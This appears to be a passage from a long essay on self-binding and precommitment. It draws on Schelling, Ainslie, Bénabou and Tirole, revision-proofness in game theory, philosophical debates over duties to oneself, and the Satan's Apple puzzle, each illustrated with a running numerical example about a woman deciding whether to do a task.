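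Betting with a friend only partly solves the problem. Schelling observed that with a real friend one mostly stakes respect, while someone who is not a real friend may be unable to collect a large sum. He proposed giving the money to a third party in advance. Reeves seems to have had the same worry about friends, because in the small print of his $1,000 offer he asked them not to claim the money if they liked him too much to take it.

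The problem becomes harder once the threat has failed. Suppose the woman owes an immediate fine of 3 for skipping the task, and her friend has promised to send the money to a charity she dislikes. Once she has skipped the task, sending the money won't get it done, and the friend gains nothing from sending it. She would pay him up to 3 not to, so if he would accept 0.5, they are both better off cancelling. But she can foresee this when she decides whether to do the task, so she expects to lose only 0.5 by skipping it, which is less than the 1 she gains. The house buyer's bet had the same weakness.

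She could let the friend keep the fine. Releasing her would then cost him 3, so she would have to pay him at least that much to do it. But he would also profit from her failures, and might start inviting her out on evenings when she should be working. A company that keeps the fines has a similar interest in collecting them, though it also needs to retain its customers.

Someone who enforces many such contracts has another reason to be firm. If the Denver psychiatrist had often kept letters back, word might have reached his other patients, and the contracts would no longer have deterred them. An ordinary friend has no such reputation to protect. Yet the psychiatrist did let one patient persuade him to keep a letter back, and the patient's argument had some merit. The letter was meant to stop a doctor from practising while he used drugs, and this doctor had stopped practising. A psychiatrist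 who never listened to such arguments would enforce the contracts more reliably, but he would sometimes end a career for no purpose.

A threat against oneself would work better if the person making it could give up the power to cancel it. Schelling imagined a law that let a person sign a contract and give up the right to release the other party from it. Under such a law, a clinic could keep a smoker in a cell for thirty days, and inspectors would check only that he was screaming for cigarettes and not about something more serious. Schelling also imagined a surgeon operating on a patient who was allergic to anaesthetics and confining the patient's head so that the patient couldn't ask him to stop.

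### What the courts will enforce

American law did not enforce promises to oneself when Schelling lectured on the subject in 1982. The person who receives a promise can always release the person who made it, so someone who promises himself never to smoke can release himself whenever he wants a cigarette. A man could check in to a weight-loss resort and agree to pay only if the staff kept him there, but they couldn't hold him when he asked to leave, and he couldn't sue them for letting him go. He could, however, bind himself by joining the army, because the army has its own interest in keeping him.

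Legal scholars have given most attention to a proposal that would let a psychiatric patient authorise a psychiatrist in advance to commit her to hospital during a future episode, even if she refused treatment at the time. Schelling pointed out that such an agreement conflicts with several constitutional rights, regardless of whether it would benefit her.

Schelling was unsure whether he wanted the law to change. A man who has arranged to forfeit money if he smokes may learn that he is dying of something else and reasonably want to smoke. But a healthy smoker could exploit any procedure for releasing the dying one. The self that wants to drink might also act first and use the law to protect its drinking. Schelling favoured cautious experiments, and he thought long-term commitments were least dangerous when the government did not have to enforce them.

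Elster did much to make Odysseus the standard example of self-binding, but he later doubted how far the model extends. Writers had long applied it to politics. Spinoza, for example, compared kings to Odysseus because they instruct their judges to disregard any royal command that breaks the law. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster argued that constitutions often fit the comparison badly, because their writers are often trying to bind opponents or successors rather than themselves, and because a society has nobody outside it to enforce the commitment.

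He also distinguished constraints that people choose for their benefits from constraints that merely turn out to be useful. The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács once told a visitor that the way to get work done was house arrest. Schelling rightly uses the story as an example of how outside pressure can defeat procrastination. But Lukács was not precommitting himself, since the government had imposed the arrest and he could not have ended it by finishing a book.

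## A threat enforced by one's own record

Nobody enforced Ziz's file, yet it kept her working for about half a year. Ainslie's theory explains how this could happen. A person's past conduct is the best evidence she has about her future conduct, so if she gives in to the temptation to skip work today, she expects less of herself from then on. The fear of losing those later days can outweigh the temptation, even if no friend or company will fine her.

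### Bargaining with later selves

The rationalist forum post *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics* summarizes Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* and quotes his description of "limited warfare among successive selves". These selves share many long-term goals, but each would prefer the others to do the work. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, gives the example of saving for retirement, which takes many small deposits. A young woman spends today's deposit because it won't be needed if her later selves save and won't be enough if they don't, although all her selves would rather that they all saved than that none did. Andreou calls this an intrapersonal Prisoner's Dilemma. In the original dilemma, two criminals each do better by informing on the other, but if both inform, both get longer sentences than if both had kept quiet.

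The woman in the running example faces the same dilemma if a new task comes up every day. Today's task is worth −1 to her, and each later task she will do is worth 2. Suppose ten more tasks lie ahead. If her later selves will do them all regardless, she gets 20 by skipping today's task and 19 by doing it. If they will skip them all regardless, she gets 0 by skipping and −1 by doing it. She skips in both cases, as does every later self, and she ends up with 0 instead of 19.

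This reasoning treats her later choices as fixed while she decides, and Ainslie denies that she can do that. In a passage that Bénabou and Tirole quote, he points out that such a person does not know what she will choose later, and that her best information is what she chose in similar circumstances before. Today's choice will become part of that record. If skipping today's task would convince her that she will skip the other ten too, she is choosing between 19 and 0, so she does the task.

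Ainslie adds that this works for people whose record is mixed. Someone who has nearly always given in has no hope left to lose, and someone who has hardly ever given in does not see today as a test. According to *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics*, Ainslie also thinks a resolution is easier to keep when it draws a bright line that people cannot pretend they haven't crossed. A man who has resolved to drink nothing knows that one glass is a breach. If he has only resolved to drink sensibly, he can have a third glass, decide that it was sensible, and remain as confident as before that he will keep his resolution next weekend.

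Bénabou and Tirole think Ainslie doesn't clearly explain why giving in today should make giving in tomorrow more likely. A person's later selves might follow a rule of giving up once she has failed, as in Ziz's file, or they might learn something from the failure.

### The file as a repeated game

Suppose the rule in the woman's file is to do every task until she misses one and to do none after that. After each task, another comes up with probability two in three. On average, she therefore has 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2 more tasks to come, which are worth 4 to her today if she will do them.

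| What she expects of her later selves | Doing today's task | Skipping it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| They will do every task if the file is unbroken, and none if it is broken | −1 + 4 = 3 | 0 | Does the task |
| They will skip every task whatever she does today | −1 | 0 | Skips |

Her later selves will reason in the same way, so whichever of these she expects will come true. This is the self-fulfilling prophecy that Ziz noticed in her own file. The optimistic version is easy to sustain, because skipping saves her 1 and a later task is worth 2, so the certain loss of a single later task would be enough to deter her. The earlier example of the overloaded file assumed that she would give up 8.5 to keep it. She would do so if she expected the file to get her through a little more than four later tasks.

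Unlike the blackmailer's threat to publish the letters, this one is subgame-perfect. If the file is broken and she expects all her later selves to skip, she does best by skipping too, so she would follow the rule of giving up.

The threat fails if she knows which task is the last. On that day she has no later tasks to lose, so she skips. On the day before, she knows she will skip the last task whatever she does now, so she again has nothing to lose, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. An uncertain end avoids this. If the chance of another task is always p, she expects p/(1 − p) later tasks, which are worth more than 1 to her if p is above one third.

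By this reasoning, Scott Alexander should have given up his month-long oath on the first evening. But he had told himself that much more than the month depended on keeping it, so he still had something to lose by breaking it on the thirtieth day.

### Starting a new file

The trouble with this threat is that the day after a breach, the woman can write a new file with the same rule, without anyone else's consent. Her old file no longer works, and if she follows its rule she will never do another task, which is worth 0 to her. When the next task comes up, a new file that works is worth 3 to her, and every later self would agree that it is better than giving up.

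If she can foresee this, the old file was never a threat. Skipping today's task and starting a new file with the next one is worth 0 + 4 = 4 to her, while doing today's task is worth 3, so she skips it. The same reasoning applies when the next task comes up, and she puts off the new file again. The friend who held her fine could ask for something in return for cancelling it, but she can cancel this penalty herself without giving anything in return.

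Economists have turned this objection into formal tests for plans. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Reconsideration-proofness*, proposed one for people whose preferences change with time. As Nozawa (2015) states it in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*, the plan must be subgame-perfect, continuing with it must be worth the same after every possible history, and it must have the highest value of all plans that meet these two conditions. Nozawa explains that the values must be equal because otherwise a person in a position where the plan was worth less would switch to the better continuation.

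The file fails because it is worth 3 while it is unbroken and 0 afterwards. The woman could try to make the two values equal by resolving to do every task whatever has happened before. That plan is always worth 3, but it isn't subgame-perfect, since she can get 4 by skipping today's task and resuming at the next one. If she can only do a task fully or skip it, and she doesn't randomize, the only subgame-perfect plan with the same value throughout is to skip every task, and that value is 0.

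Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, treated one person's planning and renegotiation between several people as the same problem. His approach, revision-proofness, is more forgiving in that a better alternative counts against a plan only if the person would stick to that alternative. Frug and Gavan (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Stability-Based Equilibria in Infinite Horizon*, describe the general method as dividing plans into good and bad ones so that a good plan never leads to a point where the person would prefer another good plan, while every bad plan leads to a point where she would prefer a good one. Frug and Gavan compare only plans that are already equilibria, whereas Asheim compared all possible courses of action.

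The file is a bad plan by this test as well, even though a new file would be just as fragile and so might seem to give the woman no reason to switch. The two files contain the same rule, and when the next task comes up her situation is the same as it was before the breach, so the method has to classify them alike. If both were good, she would prefer the new file to giving up after a breach. A good plan must never lead to such a point, so both files are bad.

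It can be harder to say which plans are good. Frug and Gavan describe an adviser who learns about a fact gradually and can usefully report on it only once. However long she has waited, she and her listener both prefer in advance that she wait a little longer. If there is a final round, the only revision-proof plan is to report then. If there is none, no division into good and bad plans meets both requirements, so no plan can be classified as either revision-proof or not. Frug and Gavan take this as a warning about using such tests where there is no fixed end. A commitment file is supposed to have no fixed end, because a known last task would unravel it. To the woman with the file, too, starting with the next task always looks better than starting today.

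### A penalty that no later self would cancel

These tests reject penalties that every later self would like to call off, but not all penalties. *Revision proofness* (Ales and Sleet, 2014) analyses games without a fixed end in which the members of a dynasty move one after another, as a person's successive selves do. It confirms that a course of action fails if the players can sustain it only by threatening to fall back on something worse than an available alternative. But in an important class of these games, a careful choice of what happens after a breach can save many, and sometimes all, of the subgame-perfect courses of action.

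The running example shows how such a rescue could work. Suppose the woman can do any fraction of a task, with the cost and the benefit in proportion. Her rule is to do the whole task every time. If she breaks it, she skips the next task, does half of the one after that, then three quarters, then seven eighths, and so on towards full effort. Another breach restarts this sequence.

On her day off she does no work and expects to do the equivalent of 1.5 tasks later, so her position is worth 2 × 1.5 = 3. On the day she does half a task, it is worth −0.5 + 3.5 = 3. Both values equal that of the unbroken rule, so she never gains by abandoning it and starting again. If she skips a task she was supposed to do in full, she gets only 2, because her later selves will then do less of the work she wanted them to do. She therefore keeps the rule, which meets all three of Kocherlakota's conditions.

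The penalty works because the self who takes the day off enjoys it, while the self who caused it by slacking the day before loses a task she valued at 2.

Probably no one follows such a rule exactly. The sequence of halves and quarters depends on her present bias and on the chance of another task, and she would have to know both. If the recovery period were slightly too pleasant, she would be tempted to take it even without a breach. Still, the example shows that the objection is about what happens after a breach. It defeats Ziz's file because a clause in the file made the first failure final.

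### A lapse as evidence

Bénabou and Tirole accept the objection to penalties of this kind, and they also dislike how many different outcomes a repeated game allows. Their own model does not use such penalties. Instead, a breach changes what the person has reason to believe about herself. She cannot reverse that change by deciding to, even if she writes a new file, because she has still learned something from the old one.

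Suppose the woman thinks there is a 1/2 chance that she has a strong will. A person with a strong will lapses on 10 per cent of days and a person with a weak will on 50 per cent. If she lapses once, the chance that her will is strong falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.30 = 1/6

After a second lapse, the chance is 1/26. Promising to forget the whole thing doesn't change these figures, but new evidence does. If she lapses once and then works three days in a row, the chance rises again to about 54 per cent.

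Her belief about the strength of her will matters because she acts on it. Suppose that every Sunday she can sign up for another week of five tasks. Preparing for the week has an immediate disutility of 6, and each task she then does is worth 2 to her, as judged on Sunday. If her will is strong, she will do 4.5 tasks on average, worth 9, and if it is weak, she will do 2.5, worth 5. If she gives a strong will a probability of 1/2, she expects the week to be worth 7 and signs up. At 1/6, she expects it to be worth about 5.67 and does not. She is indifferent at 1/4.

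So one lapse on Saturday can lose her the whole following week, without any later self having to carry out a threat. On Sunday she looks at her chances and decides that the preparation isn't worth it. The loss can also last. Three good days would restore her confidence, but she won't have them if she has stopped trying.

The theory has an odd implication for a woman whose will really is weak. Bénabou and Tirole assume that she discovers her weakness in the moment of temptation and cannot properly recall it later. They cite Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, who found that patients' reports during painful medical procedures differed systematically from their later assessments. On Saturday, she therefore knows that she will do only about half of next week's tasks. She still wants to sign up, because the preparation is a day away and counts for only 3, so next week is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to her. If she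 does Saturday's task, she loses 1 and gains the 2. If she skips it, her Sunday self will see the lapse and not sign up. She therefore does the task to keep her Sunday self from learning how weak she is.

Her Sunday self, however, can work out that weak-willed people also have a reason to behave well. In the simplest version of their model, in which strong-willed people never lapse, Bénabou and Tirole calculate how often weak-willed people can resist temptation when everyone reasons this way. Suppose a person will keep trying only if she thinks the probability that she is strong-willed is at least 1/2, and she starts at 1/3. If weak-willed people always resisted, a clean record would be no evidence of a strong will, and she would stay at 1/3. If they resist half the time, a clean record raises her belief to 1/2, so that is how often they resist. If she starts above 1/2, they can resist every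 time, because a clean record no longer needs to raise her belief. Confidence in one's own will is therefore partly self-fulfilling.

The result also depends on memory. Suppose that people in the same position forget half of their lapses. Even if weak-willed people always give in, half of them will think their record is clean, so a clean-looking record will again raise the belief from 1/3 to only 1/2. Any effort by weak-willed people would make such a record too unreliable, so they make none.

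This is a reason to keep a diary, and in the model nobody has to record a lapse for the diary to help. An honest entry takes a little effort and a convincing false one takes more, so people who worked make an entry and people who gave in leave the page blank. A reader who finds a blank page infers that the writer gave in. As long as forging an entry is enough trouble, the diary increases self-control. Bénabou and Tirole explain solemn vows in a similar way. A person is more likely to remember a vow made on a memorable occasion, and to ask herself whether she has kept it. This would give Alexander's ceremony with the fictional deities some purpose.

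The theory also implies a drawback to the outside enforcers of the previous section. If an immediate fine of 1.5 makes both strong-willed and weak-willed people do the task, the woman learns nothing about her will by doing it. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that a period of outside control never makes a person more likely to test her will afterwards and can make her less likely to. They find that, on balance, such control helps people with little confidence, harms those with moderate confidence and makes no difference to the very confident. Ziz's complaint that Beeminder is worse than a crutch is close to this finding, though it would apply only to the middle group.

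The theory has limits as a defence of the commitment file. If strong-willed people never lapse, a single failure proves that a person isn't one of them, and the file should lose its power permanently, as Ziz believed hers would. But if strong-willed people lapse on even a tenth of days, a single failure is evidence of a weak will, not proof. Most people's evidence about themselves would justify losing confidence more gradually.

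The threat also works only while a person is unsure what her own record will show. If she knew exactly how strong her will was, or remembered each temptation as vividly as she felt it, she would learn nothing from a lapse and have no reason to fear one.

### Rules that become too strict

So far every lapse has counted against her. But she may have had a fever on the day she lapsed, in which case skipping the task was sensible and is little evidence of a weak will. Bénabou and Tirole therefore add hard days, when working is so much harder that even a strong-willed person left to herself would rest. They find four basic patterns.

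| Pattern | If her will is strong | If her will is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Works except on hard days | Never works |
| Flexible | Works except on hard days | Works except on hard days |
| Bright-line | Works every day | Works except on hard days |
| Compulsive | Works every day | Never works |

The flexible rule is often the best one, but she can keep to it only if she will later be able to tell a real fever from an invented one. The rule holds if she can always tell and is confident enough to begin with, but it collapses if she can never tell, because a weak-willed person could then claim a fever whenever she liked. Being good at finding excuses makes weak-willed people laxer, since a lapse with an excuse reflects less badly on them. It makes strong-willed people stricter, because they no longer trust their own excuses and have to prove themselves even when they are ill and should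 rest.

Suppose the woman does have a strong will and no present bias, so her β is 1. With a fever, the task has a benefit of 10 and a disutility of 12, so doing it is worth 10 − 12 = −2 to her. The following week would be worth 4.5 × 4 − 6 = 12. If she expects that on Sunday she won't believe she had a fever and so won't sign up, she gets out of bed and works, accepting a loss of 2 to protect the 12. She does this because she is afraid of discovering that she cares too little about the future, though someone watching her might think she cared too much.

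Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain misers, workaholics and people with anorexia, and they argue that such people would often be better off if they could forget their lapses. This is a simple explanation for some complicated conditions, and the model gives no evidence that fear of a weak will causes them. The explanation is more convincing for ordinary rules. It also suggests why Alexander's oath was well designed. He allowed himself five days off a month without giving a reason, so he didn't have to judge his own excuses.

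The same fear can spread from one part of life to another. If the woman thinks of her will as a single thing, missing the gym is a sign that she may fail at her thesis too. This raises the stakes of every choice and makes both self-control and compulsion more likely. Ziz did this deliberately with a file in which each entry put all the others at risk. Some people do the opposite and cheerfully call themselves hopeless at exercise, so that they don't take missing the gym as a sign of how they will do at work. Ainslie calls such areas "lapse districts", after the vice districts that most cities tolerate.

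### Experiments on linked choices and lapses

Kivetz and Simonson (2002), whose work Bénabou and Tirole describe, looked for people whose rules had become too strict. They asked subjects which prize they would want if they won a lottery, in some cases a real one. About a quarter chose a luxury such as a massage or a gourmet meal over cash of equal or greater value. When the alternative to cash was credit towards grocery bills, 92 per cent took the cash. The people who turned down cash for a luxury said they would have spent the cash on something sensible, such as the rent. They were binding themselves to enjoy something, which is hard to explain if people's only problem is giving too much weight to the present.

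Kirby and Guastello (2001) came closest to testing Ainslie's idea that people treat today's choice as a forecast. For each subject, they first found two sums of money such that the subject preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but the larger one in 16 days to the smaller one in 10. They then offered the first choice again and truthfully told the subject that it would come up four more times, at ten-day intervals, and that the subject could choose differently each time. A third of the subjects now waited for the larger sum. When they added that today's choice was the best indication of later ones, 46 per cent waited, though with so few subjects the increase could have been chance. When subjects had to make one choice for the whole series, 84 per cent chose to wait.

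These results fit Ainslie's theory, since only the subjects' own expectations linked the five choices. They also show that this link can be weak. Most people preferred the patient series when they could commit to all of it, but only a third started on it voluntarily when they expected to face the choice again. Nobody in the experiment had yet failed at anything, so it concerns the fear of setting a bad precedent rather than the effect of having set one. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether people keep their rules to protect their opinion of their own will.

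An experiment by Quattrone and Tversky (1984) shows that people will act to produce good news about themselves. They led some subjects to believe that being able to keep a hand in very cold water was a sign of a healthy heart, and others that it was a sign of an unhealthy one. The first group kept their hands in for longer and the second took them out sooner, although this couldn't change the state of their hearts. The weak-willed woman who works on Saturday to reassure herself on Sunday is doing something similar, but her reassurance is useful because it leads her to sign up for the week.

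Bénabou and Tirole cite mostly clinical observations about what happens after a lapse. Baumeister, Heatherton and Tice (1994) coined the term "lapse-activated snowballing" for a common pattern in which a small breach leads to a general collapse of self-control. They argued that zero-tolerance campaigns, such as those telling teenagers to "just say no" to drugs, often backfire for this reason. Ainslie noted that people with addictions report strong urges to relapse even after years of abstinence, and that a minor disturbance to their routine can set off a new episode.

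Such collapses may happen because a lapse lowers people's confidence in themselves, or because people follow a rule like Ziz's and stop once it is broken. The first lapse might also do no damage. An exhausted man who has just lost his job may drink on Monday and again on Tuesday for the same reasons, and he would have drunk on Tuesday even if someone had locked up the bottle on Monday. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to cause lapses at random and then change what people believe about them. If people who learn that almost anyone would have given in recover faster than people who blame their own weakness, the lapse did its harm by serving as evidence of weakness.

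## The view that nobody can bind herself by will alone

Sceptics about self-binding deny that a vow or a threat can do anything by itself if it leaves a person's options, their consequences and her beliefs about herself unchanged. They accept that she can bind herself with a deposit held by a friend, a watch that uploads the distance she covers or a record of past lapses, which all give her something to lose.

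In a forum thread called *How can humans make precommitments?*, the original poster asked how anyone can carry out a threat after learning that it has failed. Some people recommended pride, a sense of honour or a visit to a notary. Another answered "We can't", using a throwaway account so that they could keep pretending to make commitments.

### A ruler who can repeal his own laws

The sceptics have a famous argument from Thomas Hobbes, who held in *Leviathan* (1651) that a ruler is never really bound by the laws he makes, because he can repeal any that trouble him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* quotes his general conclusion, that whoever can bind can also release, so someone bound only to himself is not bound. If Hobbes is right, the woman who swears on Sunday to give away $100 unless she gets to the gym by Friday has not bound herself. She has the same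 authority over the oath on Friday as she had on Sunday, so she can cancel it.

In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer turned this into a puzzle about duties. He thought that the following claims could not all be true:

- People have duties to themselves.
- If one person has a duty to another, the other can release her from it.
- Nobody can release herself from a duty.

A man who owes his friend $5 for coffee has to pay unless the friend cancels the debt. If he owes himself $5, he can cancel the debt whenever he likes, so it hardly seems to be a debt. Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself. He thought that people who say they have promised themselves something are only expressing a firm resolve in the language of promises.

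The most popular reply is that duties to oneself exist but nobody can waive them. Followers of Kant say this about the duty to respect oneself, which comes from being a person and does not end when someone no longer wants it. The reply does little to show that the woman can bind herself to go to the gym. She has a duty to go on Friday only because she took it on, and it is hard to see why she couldn't also give it up.

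Connie Rosati, Daniel Muñoz and Janis Schaab all reject Singer's claim that nobody can release herself. Rosati points out that a promise binds the person who made it until the other party releases her, even if that could happen at any time. Rosati sees no reason to treat a promise to oneself differently. G. A. Cohen had answered Hobbes in the same way, arguing that a law applies to the ruler until he repeals it.

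Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020), extends this answer to duties to oneself in general and identifies the logical error in Hobbes's reasoning. Hobbes relies on the principle that if a person may make an act permissible, the act is already permissible. But a man may ask his neighbour to lend him her bicycle, and her agreement would make it permissible for him to ride it, yet he may not take it without asking.

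### A duty without a reason

Cohen and Rosati show that a person can have a duty she can cancel, but not that the duty would affect what she does. Muñoz concedes that by itself it would not. Suppose he has promised to collect a friend from the airport and knows that she would happily let him off if he rang. The promise gives him a reason not to leave her stranded, but no reason to drive there rather than ring. When the duty is to himself, he need not even ring, because choosing to break it waives it. Muñoz argues that a real reason for an act cannot disappear merely because the person decides against the act.

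This account is close to the sceptics' original view. On it, the woman in the running example can have a duty to do her task but no reason to do it. On the day, doing the task is still worth −1 to her and skipping it 0, so she skips it.

Schaab (2024), in *Binding Oneself*, thinks that Muñoz concedes too much. In Schaab's example, a painter called Francis has just finished his masterpiece. His brother, who has always despised his work, ridicules the picture, and Francis destroys it to win his brother's approval. Afterwards Francis blames himself. If destroying the picture also released him from his duty not to destroy it, he had no duty left to violate, and his self-blame makes little sense.

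Schaab's solution is that releasing oneself from a duty is difficult and often fails. He draws on Yuliya Kanygina, who compares two people injecting themselves with an experimental drug. One is a medical student showing off. The other is a leading scientist who has decided, after careful thought, that a possible breakthrough is worth the risk to her health. Kanygina holds that only the scientist has released herself from the duty not to harm herself, because only she endorses the choice on reflection. Schaab adds that some duties belong to a particular role. A man who owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper cannot release himself from that duty just because he would like to play video games.

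People also break commitments without considering whether to cancel them. Schwenkler, in *How Temptation Works*, describes an academic who has decided to finish a section of a paper before teaching at noon. He answers emails, fetches coffee, consults a colleague and reformats his bibliography, telling himself that he is getting his writing done. Twenty minutes before class, he has added only one paragraph and one footnote. He never changed his mind about writing, so it would be odd to say that he had released himself from the commitment.

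This makes Schaab's position more believable than Muñoz's for ordinary lapses. It is weaker when someone gives in knowingly. On the day, the woman in the running example may think hard about the task, see that it is worth −1 to her, and endorse skipping it. Schaab could reply that her endorsement doesn't count because of her present bias, but he would then be assuming that her earlier self is the better judge.

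### Promising to do something and promising to punish oneself

A threat needs the prospect of a loss but, unlike a promise, it doesn't need an obligation. A blackmailer who threatens to publish someone's letters has no obligation to publish them, and his victim would gladly release him if he did. So defenders of promises to oneself could be right even if self-blackmail is impossible.

Rosati and Thomas Hill explain what promises to oneself are for by describing what a person risks when she makes one. Rosati thinks she risks her authority over herself, and Hill describes her as risking her self-respect. In the running example, enough shame would make her do the task, just as a large enough fine would.

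The shame then deters her, and it would do so even if Singer were right that she had no duty to keep her promise to herself. The philosophers disagree about whether she would deserve to feel it. That might still matter to a reflective person, who can talk herself out of shame she thinks groundless, so if Singer persuades her, her promises to herself may stop working.

Another advantage of an obligation over a fine is that it can lapse for a good reason. Schaab imagines a man who promises himself to save up for a laptop and then gets a pay rise that lets him buy it straight away. It seems proper for him to release himself from the promise. Similarly, the woman who wakes with a fever can drop her promise to do the task, but if a friend held her to a fine of 8, she would get out of bed to do it.

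But this flexibility makes a threat against herself ineffective. Suppose that the evening before, she promises herself to do the task and also to give 3 to a charity she dislikes if she skips it. Once she has skipped it, giving the money can no longer get the task done, so she has a good reason to release herself from that promise, and she can do so as calmly and carefully as Kanygina would want. Even if Schaab is right about the promise to do the task, the promise to punish herself adds nothing unless she cares about keeping it for its own sake.

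Paul Schofield tries to avoid Hobbes's argument by dividing a person's life into perspectives. He argues that a young smoker cannot release himself from the duty not to give himself lung cancer, because the demand comes from the perspective of the older man who will have the disease, and the smoker does not yet occupy that perspective. Rousseau had given a similar answer about political obligation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*, he accepted the maxim that nobody is bound by commitments to himself, but argued that each citizen is only part of the sovereign people and so can owe it duties.

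Schofield also allows for duties to one's past perspectives. These would suit Ziz's commander, because the self who made the commitment on Sunday is gone by Friday and can't release anyone from it. But that means a woman who has a fever on Friday can't be released either. Schaab also doubts that a duty counts as waivable if nobody can ever successfully waive it. Muñoz objects that Schofield's view seems to rule out sensible sacrifices, such as having one's wisdom teeth out now to avoid worse pain later.

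The view also supports an objection to self-blackmail. Schofield thinks people owe it to themselves not to severely limit their future choices. His example, from Derek Parfit, is a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who makes sure his older self cannot fund conservative causes. If the nobleman wrongs his older self, someone who sets up a fine for herself may be doing the same on a smaller scale.

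### Only the present counts

The philosopher Brian Hedden reaches the sceptics' conclusion without mentioning duties. He defends the time-slice view that what is rational for a person to do now depends only on her present beliefs and desires. Two women might wake up on Friday with exactly the same beliefs and desires, even though only one of them swore on Sunday to go to the gym, and she has forgotten it. If both stay at home, it would be strange to call only her irrational.

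Most people remember their vows, and on the time-slice view a memory counts like any other present belief. If a woman remembers choosing the early train after an hour with the timetables, she has good evidence that the early train is best, even if she has forgotten why. Her past decision then deserves only the weight she would give to advice from a well-informed friend.

A past threat likewise matters only through what it changed. If she left $100 with a friend, she now believes that she will lose the money if she breaks her commitment. If she has a commitment file and thinks that a breach would destroy her confidence, she now fears losing that confidence. Hedden's view is therefore compatible with both outside enforcement and the self-enforcing rules that Ainslie described. It rules out only threats that have changed nothing by the time they are supposed to work.

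The planning method that fits this view is sophisticated choice. A person who plans this way predicts what each later self will want to do, treats those wants as fixed, and chooses the best plan that her later selves will carry out. She applies the backward induction from the earlier examples to her own future choices.

In the running example, a naive person thinks the evening before that the task is worth 2 to her and assumes she will do it. She might pay 1 for a taxi to the library that she cannot cancel, and then stay at home the next day. A sophisticated person foresees that she would stay at home, so she books no taxi. She also makes no vow, unless she expects to feel bad about breaking it. But she would pay to set up a fine that a friend is sure to collect.

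Sophisticated planning has an unattractive side. Philosophers often discuss Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has asked to review a book. It would be best if he agreed and wrote the review, and worst if he agreed and never wrote it. He knows that he won't write it, so a sophisticated planner in his place would refuse. Refusing can look prudent, or it can look like using his own laziness as an excuse.

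The same disagreement exists in ethics. According to *Knowing yourself* (2012), actualists think people should sometimes give up an obligation in order to avoid a temptation that would lead them to do something worse, and possibilists think they never should. The paper argues that both positions have absurd consequences, because common-sense morality rests on conflicting principles.

### Satan's Apple

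In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004) describe a case in which a sophisticated planner's foresight of her own weakness does not protect her from disaster. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat every piece she takes, but if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from the Garden. She likes apple but cares much more about staying.

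Suppose the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. The whole apple is worth 1 to her and expulsion is worth −100. If she takes ten pieces and stops, she gets about 0.999. If she takes them all, she gets 1 − 100 = −99. There is no best place to stop, because taking one more piece before stopping is always slightly better, but stopping anywhere is far better than never stopping.

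Now suppose she decides about one piece at a time. (Satan can offer them all within a minute if he spends half as long on each piece as he spent on the one before.) When he holds out the eleventh piece, Eve reasons that she will take either finitely many of the others or infinitely many. If she takes finitely many, the eleventh piece won't get her expelled, and she gets more apple by taking it. If she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled anyway and may as well have the piece, so she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and is expelled from the Garden.

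Predicting her later choices doesn't help her, because taking each piece is better whatever she predicts. She can't use backward induction, because there is no last piece. She isn't present-biased either. Her preferences never change, she learns nothing new, and at every piece she can see that she is heading for a terrible result.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational. If she could commit herself at the start to stopping after ten pieces, she would do so and be fine. They therefore think her loss is no objection to the ordinary theory of rational choice, under which she should take each piece.

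Hedden defends a similar conclusion in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*. He uses "diachronic tragedy" for a series of choices that are each rational when made but together leave the person worse off than another series would have. On his account, a person's options at any moment are only the decisions she can make then. "Take ten pieces and then refuse all the rest" is not among Eve's options if she cannot control what she will do later, so she never passes up a better option. The Prisoner's Dilemma likewise leaves two people worse off than they could have been, although neither reasons badly.

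Christopher Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, replies that this defence would also undermine several well-known arguments in decision theory. The defence relies on the principle that a loss never counts against a way of choosing if the person could have avoided it by binding herself. One of the threatened arguments concerns people who revise their beliefs in unorthodox ways. A bookmaker can sell such a person a series of bets that each look fair to her when he offers them but together are certain to lose her money. Philosophers have taken this to show that her way of revising beliefs is irrational. But she too could avoid the loss if she could bind herself at the start to refuse the later bets, so by the same principle she would only be unlucky. Meacham suggests giving up the principle, which would leave Eve without this excuse.

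No single refusal would have saved Eve, so it is hard to say which piece she was wrong to take. Yet the excuse that she could not bind herself is peculiar, because nobody forced her to take any of the pieces. She could have stopped at ten without outside help by refusing the eleventh piece and every one after it, and she was physically able to refuse each of them. She didn't stop because she thought she should judge each piece afresh.

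Eve's loss is therefore a misfortune if people cannot choose a stopping point and keep to it. If some people can, they do better than Eve by her own standards, and her loss counts against judging each piece afresh. Satan's Apple can't settle whether anyone can do this, because it assumes that Eve cannot.

The running example is easier for the sceptics. When the woman skips a single task, her evening self loses 2 and her self on the day gains 1, and there is no outcome that both prefer. Her case is more like Eve's when a new task comes up every day. Then all her selves would rather do every task than none, but they still end up with 0 instead of 19.

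### Forecasting one's own decisions

A sophisticated planner treats her later choices as facts to predict, like the weather. But if it is up to her whether she does the task tomorrow, asking how likely she is to do it may seem evasive, since she could simply decide to.

Berislav Marušić defends something like this thought in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). He considers people who promise or resolve to do something difficult, such as giving up smoking, although they know that most people in their position fail. If they believe they will succeed, they seem to be ignoring the evidence. If they don't believe it, their promise seems insincere. Marušić answers that when something is up to them, they should settle whether they will do it by asking whether they have good reason to. They should use the evidence of failure to judge how difficult it will be, and plan accordingly.

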